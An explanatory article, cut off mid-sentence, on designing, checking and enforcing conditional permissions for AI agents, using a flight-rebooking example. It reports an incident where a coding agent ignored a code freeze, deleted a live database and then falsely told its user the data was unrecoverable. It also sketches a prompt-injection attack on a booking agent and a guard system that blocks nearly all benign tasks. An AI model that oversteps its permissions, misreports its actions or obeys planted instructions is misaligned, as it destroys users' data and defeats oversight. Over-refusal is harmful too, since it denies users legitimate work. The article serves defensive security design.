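# Conditional authorisations for AI agents: writing trigger conditions, verifying them and settling disputes about them

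## What is a conditional authorisation for an AI agent?

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a large language model, that operates other software to carry out tasks such as searching for flights, sending messages, editing files and paying for things. A conditional authorisation is a permission that the agent may use only after someone or something has established that a stated condition holds. People often give each other such permissions. A homeowner going on holiday asks a neighbour to call a plumber if the boiler leaks, and an investor tells a broker to sell if a share falls below $40. The person granting the permission wants somebody to act in their absence, but only in the circumstances they described.

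The neighbour and the broker are subject to restraints that software lacks. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, points out that organisations can give employees broad authority because supervision, professional obligations and possible penalties restrain how they use it, and because a sensible employee holds back when something looks wrong. An agent has no career to protect and can't be relied on to notice odd circumstances. Shajari therefore separates what an agent can do, including what its credentials let it do, from the authority that present circumstances justify. In a conditional authorisation, the stated condition has to set much of the limit on that authority.

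### The parts of the permission

A traveller might tell a booking agent, "If the airline cancels flight 417 before 18:00 on Friday, rebook me on any carrier for up to $900."

| Part | Meaning | In the flight 417 instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | The person or organisation that grants the permission and on whose behalf the agent acts | The traveller |
| Agent | The software that acts on the permission | The booking agent |
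| Permitted action | What the agent may do | Buy a seat on a replacement flight, on any carrier |
| Trigger | The event or state whose occurrence activates the permission | The airline's cancellation of flight 417 before 18:00 on Friday |
| Attester | The party, sensor or service that states that the trigger has occurred | Missing; could be the airline or a flight-status service |
| Decision point | The component that evaluates the rule and answers whether the action is permitted | Missing; could be a rule checker on the booking platform |
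| Enforcement point | The component that blocks the action or lets it through according to that answer | Missing; could be the payment service that holds the traveller's card |
| Limits | Bounds on the permitted action | $900 |
| Expiry | The moment when the permission ends | Unclear |

It is unclear when the authorisation expires, because the traveller set a deadline for the cancellation (18:00 on Friday) but none for the purchase. If the airline cancels at 17:50, may the agent still buy a ticket at 19:00, or on Saturday morning? A human assistant would guess, probably correctly. *Overlaying Governance* (2026), a paper on delegation to agents, treats the relationship as a contract whose terms include the parties, constraints and purposes of the delegation. On that view, the traveller has left much of the contract unwritten.

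Most instructions are much less specific than the one about flight 417. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) gives the example "Handle my travel", which sets no spending ceiling, no acceptable airports and no rule on non-refundable tickets. To make such an instruction enforceable, somebody has to turn it into named resources, permitted operations, limits on value and time, and a list of cases that need further approval. The flight 417 instruction sets the value limit and part of the time limit, but still allows the agent to buy a non-refundable ticket with two connections.

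The decision point and the enforcement point come from computer security and long predate AI agents. A draft of XACML, an access-control language from the standards body OASIS, defined an authorisation decision as the result that the decision point returns to the enforcement point after evaluating the applicable policy. *From Alignment to Access Control* (Baracaldo, 2026) describes how the enforcement point intercepts a request and passes it to the decision point, which looks up the relevant rules in a separate store and returns a grant or a denial. The enforcement point then carries out that decision. Because the rules are stored outside the application, an administrator can change them without rewriting it.

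In the traveller's case, the agent finds a seat for $640 and asks the payment service to pay. The service holds the request and queries the decision point, which compares $640 with the $900 limit and looks for an acceptable statement that the airline has cancelled. If both are in order, the payment goes through. All of this is conventional except the statement about the cancellation, which has to come from an outside source.

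### Event, observation, statement and decision

The words "if the airline cancels" cover four things that a working system has to distinguish. The first is the event itself, when the airline withdraws the flight. The second is an observation, when some party detects that event, for instance when a flight-status service reads the change in the airline's records. The third is the attester's statement that the event occurred, and the fourth is the decision to permit the booking. Any one of these can go wrong even when the other three are correct.

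Suppose the airline cancels flight 417 at 16:00, but the status service is using a copy of the records made at noon. The service reports that the flight is on schedule, which matches its copy, and the decision point correctly refuses the booking based on that report. The traveller is stranded because the observation was wrong, although every other step worked.

A false statement can cause the opposite harm. Suppose the flight is on time and the status service lists it correctly, but a fraudster sends a forged cancellation notice in the service's name. If the decision point cannot detect the forgery, it applies the rule correctly to the false notice, and the traveller pays for a seat they do not need.

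The decision can also fail by itself. Suppose the airline cancels the flight at 17:30 local time and the status service reports this accurately. The decision point uses the wrong time zone, calculates the time as 18:30 and refuses.

A trigger condition can name the wrong event even when every report about that event is accurate. If the airline delays flight 417 by eleven hours but never cancels it, accurate observation and reporting lead to a correct refusal, and the traveller still misses the meeting. Better data would not have helped, because the fault lies in choosing cancellation as the trigger.

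Some software for agents already builds in part of this separation. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FAVA*, present an authorisation system whose rules include one that lets a coding agent commit its work, meaning record it in the project's history, only if the tests have passed. They write the rule as

A[v, commit] ⇒ Seen(t_p, v)

where A[v, commit] means that step v receives permission to commit, and Seen(t_p, v) is true only if an earlier observation in the record establishes that the tests passed. The permission thus depends on a recorded observation. A faulty test suite that reports success on broken code would satisfy the rule completely. Zhang and colleagues accept this boundary: their formal guarantee applies to the record and the rules, and it does not extend to the language model that extracted them from ordinary text. Their system also labels each link in the record as observed,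 set by policy or inferred, and leaves the inferred links out of the decision.

A statement can be true but not apply to the case at hand. Shajari counts a piece of evidence e at time t only when Valid(e, t) ∧ Applicable(e, X_t) holds, where X_t is the current state of the system and its surroundings. He is mainly concerned with evidence that an agent deserves its authority, such as an evaluation of a trading agent under normal market conditions, but the test works equally well for attesters' statements. For example, an authentic cancellation notice for flight 417 on another day is valid but gives no grounds for rebooking this traveller.

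### Kinds of condition

Software has to check the $900 limit and the cancellation in different ways. The limit is a transaction condition, which software can check from the proposed action itself. The price appears in the proposed booking, so the decision point only needs to read it. The cancellation is an external condition, which concerns the world outside the proposed action. The new booking doesn't show whether the airline withdrew the old one.

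Access control has allowed for external conditions for some time. In guidance for US federal agencies, Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues (2014) define attribute-based access control as a method that checks requests against policy using attributes of the requester, the object and the operation and, "in some cases, environment conditions". A cancelled flight fits the last category imperfectly, because a computer can read the time of day from its own clock but relies on someone else to report the cancellation.

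Whether the tests pass is also external to the commit, but the system that guards the commit can monitor the tests as they run. Conditions that are this easy to check are common. Zhang and colleagues collected the instruction files that developers write for coding agents in public software projects active in 2026. They found rules about sequence in 90% of the projects, such as a ban on committing before the tests have run, and nested or conditional rules in over 40%, such as allowing internet access only for querying an official interface. In coding projects, the evidence is usually on the same machine as the agent, so these figures are little guide to how people will phrase permissions that depend on an airline.

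Conditions also differ in how long they have to hold. The traveller's wording makes the trigger a one-off event, so the agent may book at time t if the airline cancelled the flight at some earlier time s, and s is before 18:00 on Friday. Had the traveller written "while flight 417 is cancelled", the agent could book at t only if the flight were still cancelled at t. The two wordings give different results if the airline cancels at 15:00 and reinstates the flight at 16:30. After 16:30, the first wording still lets the agent spend $900 on a replacement for a flight that is going to depart, but the second does not. Under the second wording, an agent that checked at 16:29 and paid at 16:31 would have acted on a stale authorisation, which is a permission that was valid at the check but lost its basis before the action took effect.

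Shajari's main example is a condition that must stay true. A principal lets a trading agent place orders without supervision, based on certain assumptions about volatility, liquidity and the quality of market data. When a severe disruption breaks those assumptions, the system restricts the agent to smaller positions, to orders that a human must approve, or to recommendations only, even though neither the agent nor its credentials have changed.

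### Approving each action

The traveller could avoid most of these difficulties by asking the agent to find a flight and wait for approval. UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a set of lecture slides on agent systems, describes a strict form of this approval. The agent prepares the exact action, including its targets, values, timing and preconditions. A human then approves a digest of it, a short code that changes if anyone alters the content. In the slides' example, the approval expires after fifteen minutes and works only once, and the system checks the preconditions again just before it acts. If anything has changed, the agent must prepare a new proposal.

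An approval of this kind covers one exact effect and, in the slides' phrase, "never a goal", whereas a conditional authorisation covers a class of actions that the principal has not seen. The traveller does not know on Wednesday which carrier will have seats on Friday, or at what price, so they leave the choice open. Some payment protocols store such a permission as an open mandate, a signed record that states constraints without yet naming a purchase.

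The flight 417 instruction probably conflicts with the slides. They reserve exact human approval for consequential effects outside the system, such as sending an email or publishing a grade, and buying a $900 ticket looks at least as consequential. They also warn against treating an unavailable operator as one who has given permission. The traveller can fairly reply that they gave explicit permission in advance, so nobody is inferring consent from their silence. The first objection is stronger, because the traveller gives up the chance to reject a bad itinerary. In return, they get a seat even if the airline cancels while they are asleep and the remaining seats sell out within the hour.

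The two methods are easy to combine. The traveller could let the agent book anything under $400 once the airline cancels, but require it to get approval for anything between $400 and $900.

### Why an instruction in a prompt is not an enforced condition

The simplest way to give an agent a condition is to write it in the prompt, the text the model reads before it acts. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was testing a coding agent from Replit during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the live system. The agent had explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval. Fortune (2025) reported that it ran unauthorised commands anyway and wiped data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies from the live database. Most of the details come from Lemkin's own posts, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly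 confirmed that the agent had deleted production data and called the deletion unacceptable.

Lemkin had in effect granted a conditional authorisation, under which the agent could change the live system once a human approved. But he had no enforcement point. In the words of the UT Austin slides, "the freeze was words; the credentials were real". A single credential opened both the development and live databases, so nothing blocked the destructive command.

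Afterwards the agent told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he did. It also explained its conduct by saying it had panicked, and there is no particular reason to trust that explanation more than its claim about restoring the data. A principal who relied on an agent to attest that its own trigger condition had been met would be in the same position, so the slides do not count an agent's own report as evidence.

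Masad announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones, improve its recovery tools and build a mode in which the agent can only plan. Separation removes the agent's access to live databases, which is simpler than checking a condition and may be enough for a code freeze. It would not work for the traveller, because the booking agent must be able to spend the money if the airline cancels.

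Baracaldo uses the term "Pretty Please" enforcement for writing a rule into a prompt and hoping the model follows it, and she attributes the database deletion to this practice. She objects that the same model both reads the rule and decides whether to follow it, and that its behaviour varies. Even a harmless event such as a missing file can lead an agent to take actions that nobody asked for. Attackers can also manipulate an agent deliberately, for example through prompt injection, which means planting instructions in material that the agent will read. An attacker could write on a web page that flight 417 is cancelled and that the booking agent should buy a certain ticket at once. Baracaldo still wants developers to describe rules in prompts, because this helps the model choose sensible plans. She also accepts that there is no strict mechanism for enforcing vague requirements, such as a ban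 on flattery. A cancelled flight and a $900 limit are concrete enough that a strict mechanism should enforce them.

Training a model to follow instructions more faithfully narrows the gap, but Baracaldo thinks no known method closes it. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, a Reuters story.

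The alternative is to keep the rule where the model cannot reinterpret it. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) describes a system that converts instructions into Cedar, a policy language, and has a separate program apply them. An attacker who persuades the model still hasn't changed the rule. If the separate program hits an error, it fails closed, meaning it refuses the action when it cannot establish the condition. The conversion is still a weak point. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) observes that existing approaches usually leave it to a language model whose output nobody has validated, so the separate program may enforce the wrong rule.

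Results from Zhang and colleagues suggest that strict enforcement can stop nearly all prohibited actions but can also block most permitted ones. On 190 test cases with labelled records of what the agent had done, their system made the right decision every time, while GuardAgent, a guard that according to Baracaldo works purely through prompts, was right in 59.5% of cases. On 359 tasks from the OpenAgentSafety benchmark, where the system had to work from written task descriptions, it scored 84.4%. It blocked 301 of the 303 tasks that it should have blocked, but also 54 of the 56 that it should have allowed. A crude text filter that blocked all 359 got the same score. A system this cautious would refuse to buy the traveller a new ticket even when the airline really had cancelled the flight.

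## How can a trigger condition be written so that software can test it?

Software can test a trigger condition if it is written as a formula over data that the decision point can read. For the price limit, the formula is a single comparison. The cancellation condition is harder to express because airlines reinstate flights, notices arrive late, and the traveller wants only one new ticket. Rule languages differ mainly in how many of these complications they can express, and software that evaluates the more expressive ones generally has to keep a record of past events.

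### Rules about the present request

In the simplest languages, a rule is a test on attributes, as in attribute-based access control. Cedar, which Amazon released in 2023, works this way. The traveller's instruction could look like this:

```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"booking-agent",
  action == Action::"buySeat",
  resource
)
when {
  context.priceUSD <= 900 &&
  context.flight417Cancelled
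};
```

In Cedar, `context` is a record of facts sent with the request. Cedar refuses any action that no policy permits, and one matching `forbid` policy overrides all `permit` policies.

A decision point that uses XACML, the older language from OASIS, returns one of four answers: Permit, Deny, NotApplicable or Indeterminate. It returns NotApplicable when no rule covers the request, and Indeterminate when it could not evaluate a rule, for instance because an attribute was missing. An enforcement point that allows an action only on Permit will block the action on NotApplicable and Indeterminate too.

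Cedar skips a policy that produces an error, so what happens when the flight status is missing depends on how the rule is written. In the policy above, the missing fact makes Cedar skip the permission, and the agent cannot buy. Suppose the traveller's software instead permits all purchases up to $900 and adds a separate policy that forbids them when `flight417Cancelled` is false. The missing fact then makes Cedar skip the prohibition, and the purchase goes through. The two versions behave identically when the data is complete. Checking requests against a schema can catch the missing fact, but making the external condition part of the permission is safer.

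Neither language stores anything between requests, so another component has to keep `flight417Cancelled` up to date, and the rule doesn't show whether that value is a minute old or a day old. Limits of this kind are deliberate. *Mandato* (2026), a design for signed agent mandates, uses a constraint language too weak to express arbitrary programs, so that software can explain each decision in one line per test and nobody has to audit the rule as if it were a program.

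### Duties, and permissions that run out

Some permissions depend on what the requester does. Under provisional authorisation, an idea from security research around 2000, the system grants a request provided that somebody first takes a stated step, such as signing a record. XACML has a related feature called an obligation, which the decision point attaches to its answer and the enforcement point must carry out. The traveller's system could permit the purchase provided that the agent first saves a copy of the cancellation notice.

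The agent can save the notice itself but can't cancel the flight, so a duty to save the notice before buying is a poor substitute for a trigger. The duty is still useful alongside a trigger, because the saved notice is evidence if the traveller later disputes the purchase. Duties that fall due after the action are weaker. For example, if the system permits a purchase on condition that the agent sends a receipt within an hour, a missing receipt can't undo the payment.

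Usage control (UCON) extends the authorisation decision over the whole time a permission is in use. Shajari credits it with introducing continuity of authorisation, attributes that change with use, and decisions that continue during use. A UCON condition can apply before use, during use or both. A condition that applies during use adds little to a one-second purchase. It would matter if the agent placed a 24-hour hold on a seat, because the system could release the hold if the airline reinstated flight 417.

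An attribute that changes with use can limit the agent to one ticket. The system stores the number of purchases remaining, which starts at 1 and drops to 0 when the agent buys. If the system lowers the number before it sends the payment, and the card company declines the card, the traveller loses the permission without getting a seat. If it waits until the payment succeeds, it can allow two purchases that start within the same second, because the number is still 1 when it checks each of them.

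### Roles that an event switches on

Another approach attaches the trigger to a role. In role-based access control, an administrator gives permissions to a role, such as "night nurse", then gives the role to people. Temporal versions of the model add schedules and triggers that enable or disable roles. For example, enabling the night-doctor role can also enable the night-nurse role.

The traveller's system could define a "rebooker" role with permission to spend up to $900. A cancellation notice would enable the role, and a reinstatement would disable it. In the original temporal model, triggers respond to changes in other roles, so the airline's notice would have to be entered as a request to enable the role. Checking a purchase is then quick, because the decision point only looks up whether the role is active.

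If the cancellation notice never arrives, the role stays off and the agent buys nothing, but if the reinstatement notice never arrives, the role stays on and the agent can still spend the money. Having the role switch off after two hours unless a fresh notice renews it would limit the damage.

### Rules about the order of events

Temporal logic lets a rule refer to the sequence of events directly. Its past-time form uses only what has happened up to now, which suits authorisation, because the decision point has to answer before the future arrives. Two operators are enough for flight 417:

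- *p* S *q*, read "*p* since *q*", is true at a step if *q* was true at that step or an earlier one, and *p* has been true at every step after it up to now.
- H *p*, read "historically *p*", is true if *p* has been true at every step so far.

The rule is then

buy ⇒ (¬reinstated S cancelled) ∧ (price ≤ 900) ∧ H ¬bought

The condition lets the agent buy only if the airline has cancelled the flight and not reinstated it since, the price is at most $900, and the log contains no earlier purchase under this permission. Here "cancelled" is true only when the airline cancels flight 417 before 18:00 on Friday, so its definition includes the traveller's deadline.

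Software can evaluate the "since" part without rereading the log. If S_i is its value at step i, then

S_i = cancelled_i ∨ (¬reinstated_i ∧ S_{i−1}), with S_0 = false.

A cancellation sets the value to true, a reinstatement sets it to false, and anything else leaves it alone. The monitor therefore stores a single bit, however long the log grows. This is how the rule works out over one eventful Friday:

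| Time | Event | Not reinstated since cancelled | Price at most $900 | No earlier purchase | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14:10 | Airline delays flight 417 | False | | True | |
| 15:00 | Airline cancels flight 417 | True | | True | |
| 15:05 | Agent proposes a $1,040 seat | True | False | True | Refuse |
| 16:30 | Airline reinstates flight 417 | False | | True | |
| 16:32 | Agent proposes a $640 seat | False | True | True | Refuse |
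| 17:20 | Airline cancels flight 417 again | True | | True | |
| 17:25 | Agent proposes a $640 seat | True | True | True | Permit |
| 17:26 | Log records the purchase | True | | False | |
| 17:40 | Agent proposes a $580 seat | True | True | False | Refuse |

The refusal at 16:32 results from using "since", which captures the wording "while flight 417 is cancelled". The traveller's own sentence literally translates to "cancelled at some point in the past", which would let the agent buy the $640 seat. Most travellers would probably want the "since" version, but a translator that silently picked either would be guessing.

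A second proposal made between 17:25 and 17:26 would also pass, because the log wouldn't yet show the first purchase. Temporal logic doesn't settle when to count a permission as used, and a correct formula can still give the wrong answer if the log lags behind events.

Metric temporal logic adds time bounds to the operators. A bound on "since" can set the purchase deadline that the traveller left out. If the rule requires a cancellation within the last two hours with no reinstatement since, a cancellation at 17:20 lets the agent buy until 19:20. The monitor must then store the cancellation time as well as the single bit.

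### Conditions that are not yet true or false

Some triggers depend on future events. If the airline has not cancelled flight 417 by 16:00 on Friday, the statement "the airline cancels flight 417 before 18:00 on Friday" is neither true nor false yet. Researchers in runtime verification, which checks a running system against a formula, use three verdicts to handle this. A monitor reports true if every possible continuation of the log satisfies the formula, false if no continuation does, and "not yet known" otherwise. The verdict on the traveller's statement stays at "not yet known" until the airline cancels or the deadline passes, and is final after that.

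Without a deadline, a verdict may never arrive:

| Condition | Can a finite log confirm it? | Can a finite log refute it? |
|---|---|---|
| The airline cancels flight 417 before 18:00 on Friday | Yes, when the airline cancels | Yes, once 18:00 passes |
| The airline eventually refunds the old ticket | Yes, when the refund arrives | No, because it could still come |
| The airline never reinstates flight 417 | No, because it still could | Yes, when the airline reinstates it |
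| The airline eventually answers every complaint | No, because another complaint could follow | No, because an answer could still come |

No log can confirm the condition in "rebook me if the airline has cancelled for good", because "for good" has no end point. Changing the condition to "not reinstated before the scheduled departure" makes it testable, but the software can't confirm it until departure, when the remaining seats may have gone. Under the past-time rule, the software checks only that the flight has not been reinstated so far. This avoids the wait, but the airline may reinstate the flight a minute after the purchase.

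The monitor may also be unable to give an answer because its log is incomplete. At 18:05 the log may contain no cancellation because the airline didn't cancel, or because it cancelled at 17:55 and the notice hasn't arrived yet. The monitor can report false only on the assumption that the log is complete up to 18:00. A system can wait for late notices, say until 18:15, but how long it should wait depends on how reliable the attester is. For enforcement, the monitor should record "has not happened yet" and "no usable data" separately, because in the first case the agent should keep watching, and in the second somebody should find out what is wrong with the data.

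### A first check that leaves a remainder

A decision point sometimes receives part of the information a rule needs early and the rest only later. In Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, the authorisers that decide on requests receive the requester's identity and the type of object concerned, but not the object's contents. An administrator who wants to let Alice create storage claims only in the class "dev" must currently authorise her to create claims in any class, and remember to block the unwanted ones with a separate rule at a later step called admission.

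Käldström proposed in *KEP-5681* (2025) that an authoriser should also be able to answer "conditional". It would use partial evaluation, which means working out a rule as far as the known facts allow and keeping what is left over. In his example, one rule permits anything that Bob asks for within a group of object types, and another permits Alice to create storage claims if the class is "dev". The first check gives three different results for three users:

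- Alice gets a conditional answer. Everything in her rule is already true except the storage class, so the remainder is `object.spec.storageClassName == "dev"`.
- Bob gets permission at once, because his rule doesn't depend on the object.
- Eve, who has no permissions, gets a refusal at once, and the server never spends effort on decoding her request.

The server keeps Alice's remainder with her request and evaluates it at admission, when the object is available. A booking platform could do the same. When the agent starts looking for seats, the platform can confirm that the agent acts for this traveller and is allowed to buy tickets. It would keep "price at most 900, and flight cancelled" as the remainder and evaluate it once the agent has picked a seat.

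In Käldström's design, the later step evaluates exactly the remainder that the first step produced and has no access to the policy store. Käldström rejects the simpler design of running the whole rule again at the later step, partly because an administrator might edit the policy in between, so that one request would pass half of the old policy and half of the new. Under Käldström's design, if an administrator tightens the policy between the two steps, the change doesn't affect a request already in progress. This hardly matters for a web request that lasts milliseconds, but if an agent held a remainder from Wednesday to Friday, the platform itself would have to recheck the permission before paying.

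The proposal handles errors more carefully than Cedar does. If a condition that would allow the request produces an error, the server ignores that condition. If a condition that would deny the request produces an error, a configured failure mode determines whether the error counts as a refusal or as no opinion, in which case the next authoriser decides. The design also guards against conditional answers whose conditions are never checked. The server will not start if an administrator turns the feature on but turns off the component that enforces the conditions, and it rejects a conditional answer for any kind of request that the later enforcement step does not cover.

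Each of Käldström's conditions must be a deterministic function of the request, its options and the stored object, so the same inputs always give the same answer. A condition therefore cannot look up a flight, but it can read a flight's status from the stored object. For example, a rule could let the agent change a booking only if the flight status field in the traveller's booking record reads "cancelled". That rule is easy to test, but whoever has permission to write to the field becomes the attester.

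Conditional authorisation is new to Kubernetes, and the preview documentation marks it as experimental and off by default. In a March conference talk, *SIG Auth*, Láznička and Käldström (2026) listed the proposal as merged but its implementation as unfinished. The current version of Käldström's proposal names Kubernetes 1.37 as the first release to include the feature, as an experiment. Kubernetes (2026) announced that version in August.

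### A permission that the agent carries with it

A booking agent may have to show its permission to a ticket seller that has never dealt with the traveller. *Agent Authorization Envelope (AAE)* (Kroehl, 2026) specifies a signed document for this purpose, with three compulsory parts: a mandate that lists the permitted actions, constraints such as a maximum transaction value, and a validity period. The mandate can also contain grants, which set finer conditions on an action. Each grant is marked "allow", "hold" or "forbid".

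When the agent proposes a transaction, the seller's software looks for grants that match the action. If any of them is marked "forbid", the software returns DENY. Otherwise it checks the matching grants in order until it finds one whose tests all pass. It returns PERMIT if that grant is marked "allow" and PENDING if it is marked "hold". In every other case it returns DENY. A PENDING transaction waits until the principal, or someone the mandate names, signs an approval for that transaction only.

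These marks can express the compromise between automatic booking and approval with an "allow" grant for prices from $0 to $400 and a "hold" grant for prices from $401 to $900.

Grants permit only three kinds of test: whether a field exactly equals a given text, belongs to a given list, or is a whole number within a given range. Kroehl forbids any test that depends on a clock, a counter or stored data, because two verifiers given the same mandate and transaction must produce byte-identical results. Every verdict includes a record of each test, the value it examined and the limit it applied. An outsider can therefore recompute the decision months later, which would be valuable in a dispute.

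But the same restriction rules out the formula for flight 417, because software needs a memory to evaluate "since". The closest a grant can get is to test whether the transaction's `flight_status` field equals "cancelled". That test passes regardless of who entered the word or when. Kroehl acknowledges that a verdict does not establish whether a condition still holds when the agent acts, and he leaves this to future work. A grant also cannot limit the agent to one ticket. A range test with a ceiling of $900 approves a $900 purchase and will approve the same purchase again an hour later, because it limits each payment but not the total.

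For single use, the validity part has a separate setting that makes the seller record the document's identifier and refuse any later use of it. The draft is inconsistent about when a document counts as used. One passage has the seller reject it after the first successful authorisation, but the ordered list of checks has the seller record the identifier before checking the action and the constraints. If a programmer followed the list literally, a refused attempt to buy a $1,040 seat would use up the traveller's permission.

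Kroehl's text is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force and that carries no endorsement by itself. According to its document history, the first version dates from May 2026, and the draft left the stream for independent submissions in July. The September version expires in March 2027. Kroehl says the design comes from a system in production since March 2026, and he reports that a separately written implementation reproduced the expected results of all 26 published test cases. Those cases cover grants and approvals but not revocation.

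### Translating ordinary language into a rule

Few travellers will write temporal logic, so a program usually has to translate what they say. The survey of instruction files by Zhang and colleagues showed that demand for such translation is already large in coding projects. Their authorisation system, FAVA, uses the language model only for translation and has a conventional program make the decision.

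The model reads the task and fills in a structured record with five fields: the intent, the assets, the actions, the obligations and the destinations that data may reach. Each entry points to the text that supports it. A fixed program then turns the record into a permission graph. Its nodes include files, tool calls and destinations, and its edges show where data flows, which steps must come before others and which events caused others. As the agent works, the system adds what it observes to the graph and checks again before every action that has an effect.

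An SMT solver does the checking. It searches for values that satisfy a set of logical statements, or proves that none exist. One of those statements is the rule "commit only if tests_passed", written as A[v, commit] ⇒ Seen(t_p, v). When the agent tries to commit, the system adds the statement that A[v, commit] is true, because the step cannot run without that permission. If the graph contains no passing test, Seen(t_p, v) is false, so the statements contradict each other and the system blocks the commit. Once the tests pass, the contradiction disappears. The rule "pay only if cancelled" would have the same form. For a forbidden data flow, the solver also traces the path that caused the violation.

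The formula has the same gap as the literal translation of the traveller's sentence. If an agent ran the tests, saw them pass, rewrote half the code and then committed it, the formula would still be satisfied, because the earlier observation of passing tests would still be in the graph. A stricter rule would be "not edited since the tests passed", which has the same form as "not reinstated since cancelled".

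Zhang and colleagues tested FAVA on 801 cases and report that it made the right decision in 90.5% of them. The average conceals a large difference between cases where FAVA received clear evidence and cases where it had to interpret text. It made no mistakes on 225 cases from the ActPlane benchmark, most of which came with labelled records. The other 576 came from OctoBench, which tests whether coding agents follow instructions, and OpenAgentSafety:

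| | OctoBench | OpenAgentSafety | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited cases blocked | 196 of 201 | 301 of 303 | 497 of 504 |
| Benign cases allowed | 1 of 16 | 2 of 56 | 3 of 72 |
| Correct decisions | 90.8% | 84.4% | 86.8% |

A program that refused everything would have been right in 504 of these 576 cases (87.5%), slightly more often than FAVA, because the benchmarks contain seven prohibited cases for every benign one. A real booking agent would presumably receive mostly legitimate requests.

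Zhang and colleagues trace many of FAVA's wrong refusals to the translation. The solver is probably not the cause, because FAVA blocks an action even when the solver finds no violation if the translated record marks the task as sensitive, dangerous or ambiguous. In one case, a user asked for an apology that quoted an offensive remark, and the system treated the quotation as new abuse. In others, the translation recorded a harmless local operation as one that sends data outside. Wrong approvals were rare but had a similar origin. For one coding task, the translation left out all of the project's testing and export rules, so the solver had nothing to enforce and allowed the action.

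Zhang and colleagues removed the components one at a time and found that the solver is still necessary. When they replaced it with a simpler local check, accuracy fell from 90.8% to 25.8% on OctoBench and from 84.4% to 61.6% on OpenAgentSafety. The solver is also fast, with a median check time of 0.845 milliseconds, while the initial translation took an average of 18.9 seconds on OctoBench.

FAVA's formal guarantee applies only after the translation, so if the language model drops "before 18:00" from the traveller's sentence, the solver will enforce a rule without a deadline. A better solver cannot fix this, but the traveller can help. The system could show them a few hypothetical scenarios for that Friday, rather than a formula, and ask what the agent should have done in each. A traveller who doesn't know temporal logic can still say whether they would have wanted the $640 seat at 16:32,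 two minutes after the airline reinstated the flight.

### What an external condition has to state

Whichever language the rule uses, an external condition must specify seven things, most of which a price limit doesn't need. The traveller's sentence gives only part of the predicate and part of the deadline. The completed version below is one reasonable reading among several.

| Field | What it settles | A possible entry for flight 417 |
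|---|---|---|
| Exact predicate | Which event counts | The airline marks flight 417, departing on the traveller's ticketed date, as cancelled; a delay of any length does not count |
| Source | Whose statement the decision point accepts | The airline's own status feed |
| Time zone | Which clock the times refer to | Local time at the departure airport |
| Deadline | The latest time for the event, for the report of it and for the action | Cancellation before 18:00 on Friday, report by 18:15, purchase by 20:00 |
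| Treatment of revisions | What happens if the source changes its statement | A reinstatement before the purchase suspends the permission, and a new cancellation before 18:00 restores it |
| Default if unknown | What the agent does without a usable statement | Buy nothing and alert the traveller |
| Resolver | Who decides a dispute about the event | A person or panel that both sides accept in advance |

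The predicate needs the most thought. Airlines can renumber a flight, merge it with a later one or divert it to another city, and none of these is clearly a cancellation. A principal who cares about reaching a meeting might do better to replace "cancelled" with "if the airline's latest estimate has me arriving after 09:00 on Saturday". That condition also covers the eleven-hour delay, but the estimate may change every few minutes, so the rule for handling revisions matters more.

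If the rule contains only one time, the decision point cannot determine whether a cancellation at 17:55 is in time when the notice arrives at 18:05. It has to compare the 18:00 deadline with the time the airline cancelled, and use the time the notice arrived only to decide how long to wait. A statement with a single timestamp is therefore of little use near the deadline unless it is clear which of these times it records.

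For the default, refusing is the usual advice, but refusing isn't free. If the status feed fails on Friday afternoon, an agent that fails closed leaves the traveller stranded just as surely as a false report would. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) offers a finer rule. It describes a delegation as a set of actions that satisfy four kinds of requirement, concerning meaning, evidence, procedure and institutional rules. Inside the set the agent may act, at its boundary it must ask, and outside it must escalate the matter or abstain. Where the requirements are uncertain, the paper permits an action a only if

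Pr(all four requirements hold) ≥ α(R(a))

where R(a) measures how serious the action is and the threshold α never falls as R(a) rises. Under such a rule, an agent that is fairly sure of the cancellation could reserve a seat with free cancellation but would have to ask before buying a $900 ticket that nobody will refund. The formula is only as good as the probability that goes into it. A language model's own estimate that a flight is "90% likely" to have been cancelled would bring back the unreliable judgement that the formal rule was there to replace.

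A permission that covers more than one trip needs further terms. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* includes conditions for renewal and for approval by two people among the terms an enforceable permission should state. A company that lets an agent rebook all its staff for a year probably needs these conditions, although a single rebooking doesn't.

The traveller and the booking platform should choose the resolver before Friday. Until the airline acts, neither knows which reading of "cancelled" will cost them money, so neither has much reason to insist on a resolver likely to favour them.

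## Who establishes that the trigger has occurred, and how reliable are they?

The flight 417 rule works only if someone tells the decision point that the airline has cancelled the flight. This attester could be the booking agent, the seller of the replacement ticket, the airline, a flight-status service, or several of these together.

| Attester | What it can observe | What it could gain from a false statement | How it tends to fail |
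|---|---|---|---|
| The booking agent | Any page, email or app screen that it can open | Nothing for itself, but its operator may earn commission on a sale | Misreads a page, stops watching early or believes planted text |
| The ticket seller (the counterparty) | Its own seats and prices | A sale of up to $900 | Reports a cancellation on thin evidence |
| The airline (which controls the event) | Its own decision, before anyone else | Fewer or later refunds, if it records a cancellation late or calls it a delay | Publishes late, or uses "cancelled" differently from the traveller |
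| A flight-status service | Airline feeds, airport records and aircraft positions | Little from one flight, unless somebody bribes it | Uses an old copy, confuses two flights or goes offline |
| Several combined | Whatever the members can observe | Less, because a cheat needs help from several members | Members copy the same source, or one outage blocks them all |

The airline is the best informed, but unlike the others, it can also make the statement true. An airline with a half-empty flight 417 could cancel it and hope that some passengers' agents buy seats on its evening flight. Checking the notice's accuracy would not protect the traveller, because the notice would be accurate. A principal who worries about this can bar the agent from buying from whoever controls the trigger, though the agent would then have fewer seats to choose from.

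The ticket seller is the least reliable party to confirm that the trigger has occurred. Unless it is also the airline, it can't tell whether flight 417 will depart, and it makes money whenever the trigger is confirmed.

An attester can be reliable about one fact and useless for another. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) describes a check for this, in which every source has a profile of the properties it can establish, set independently of the source. The system then counts only

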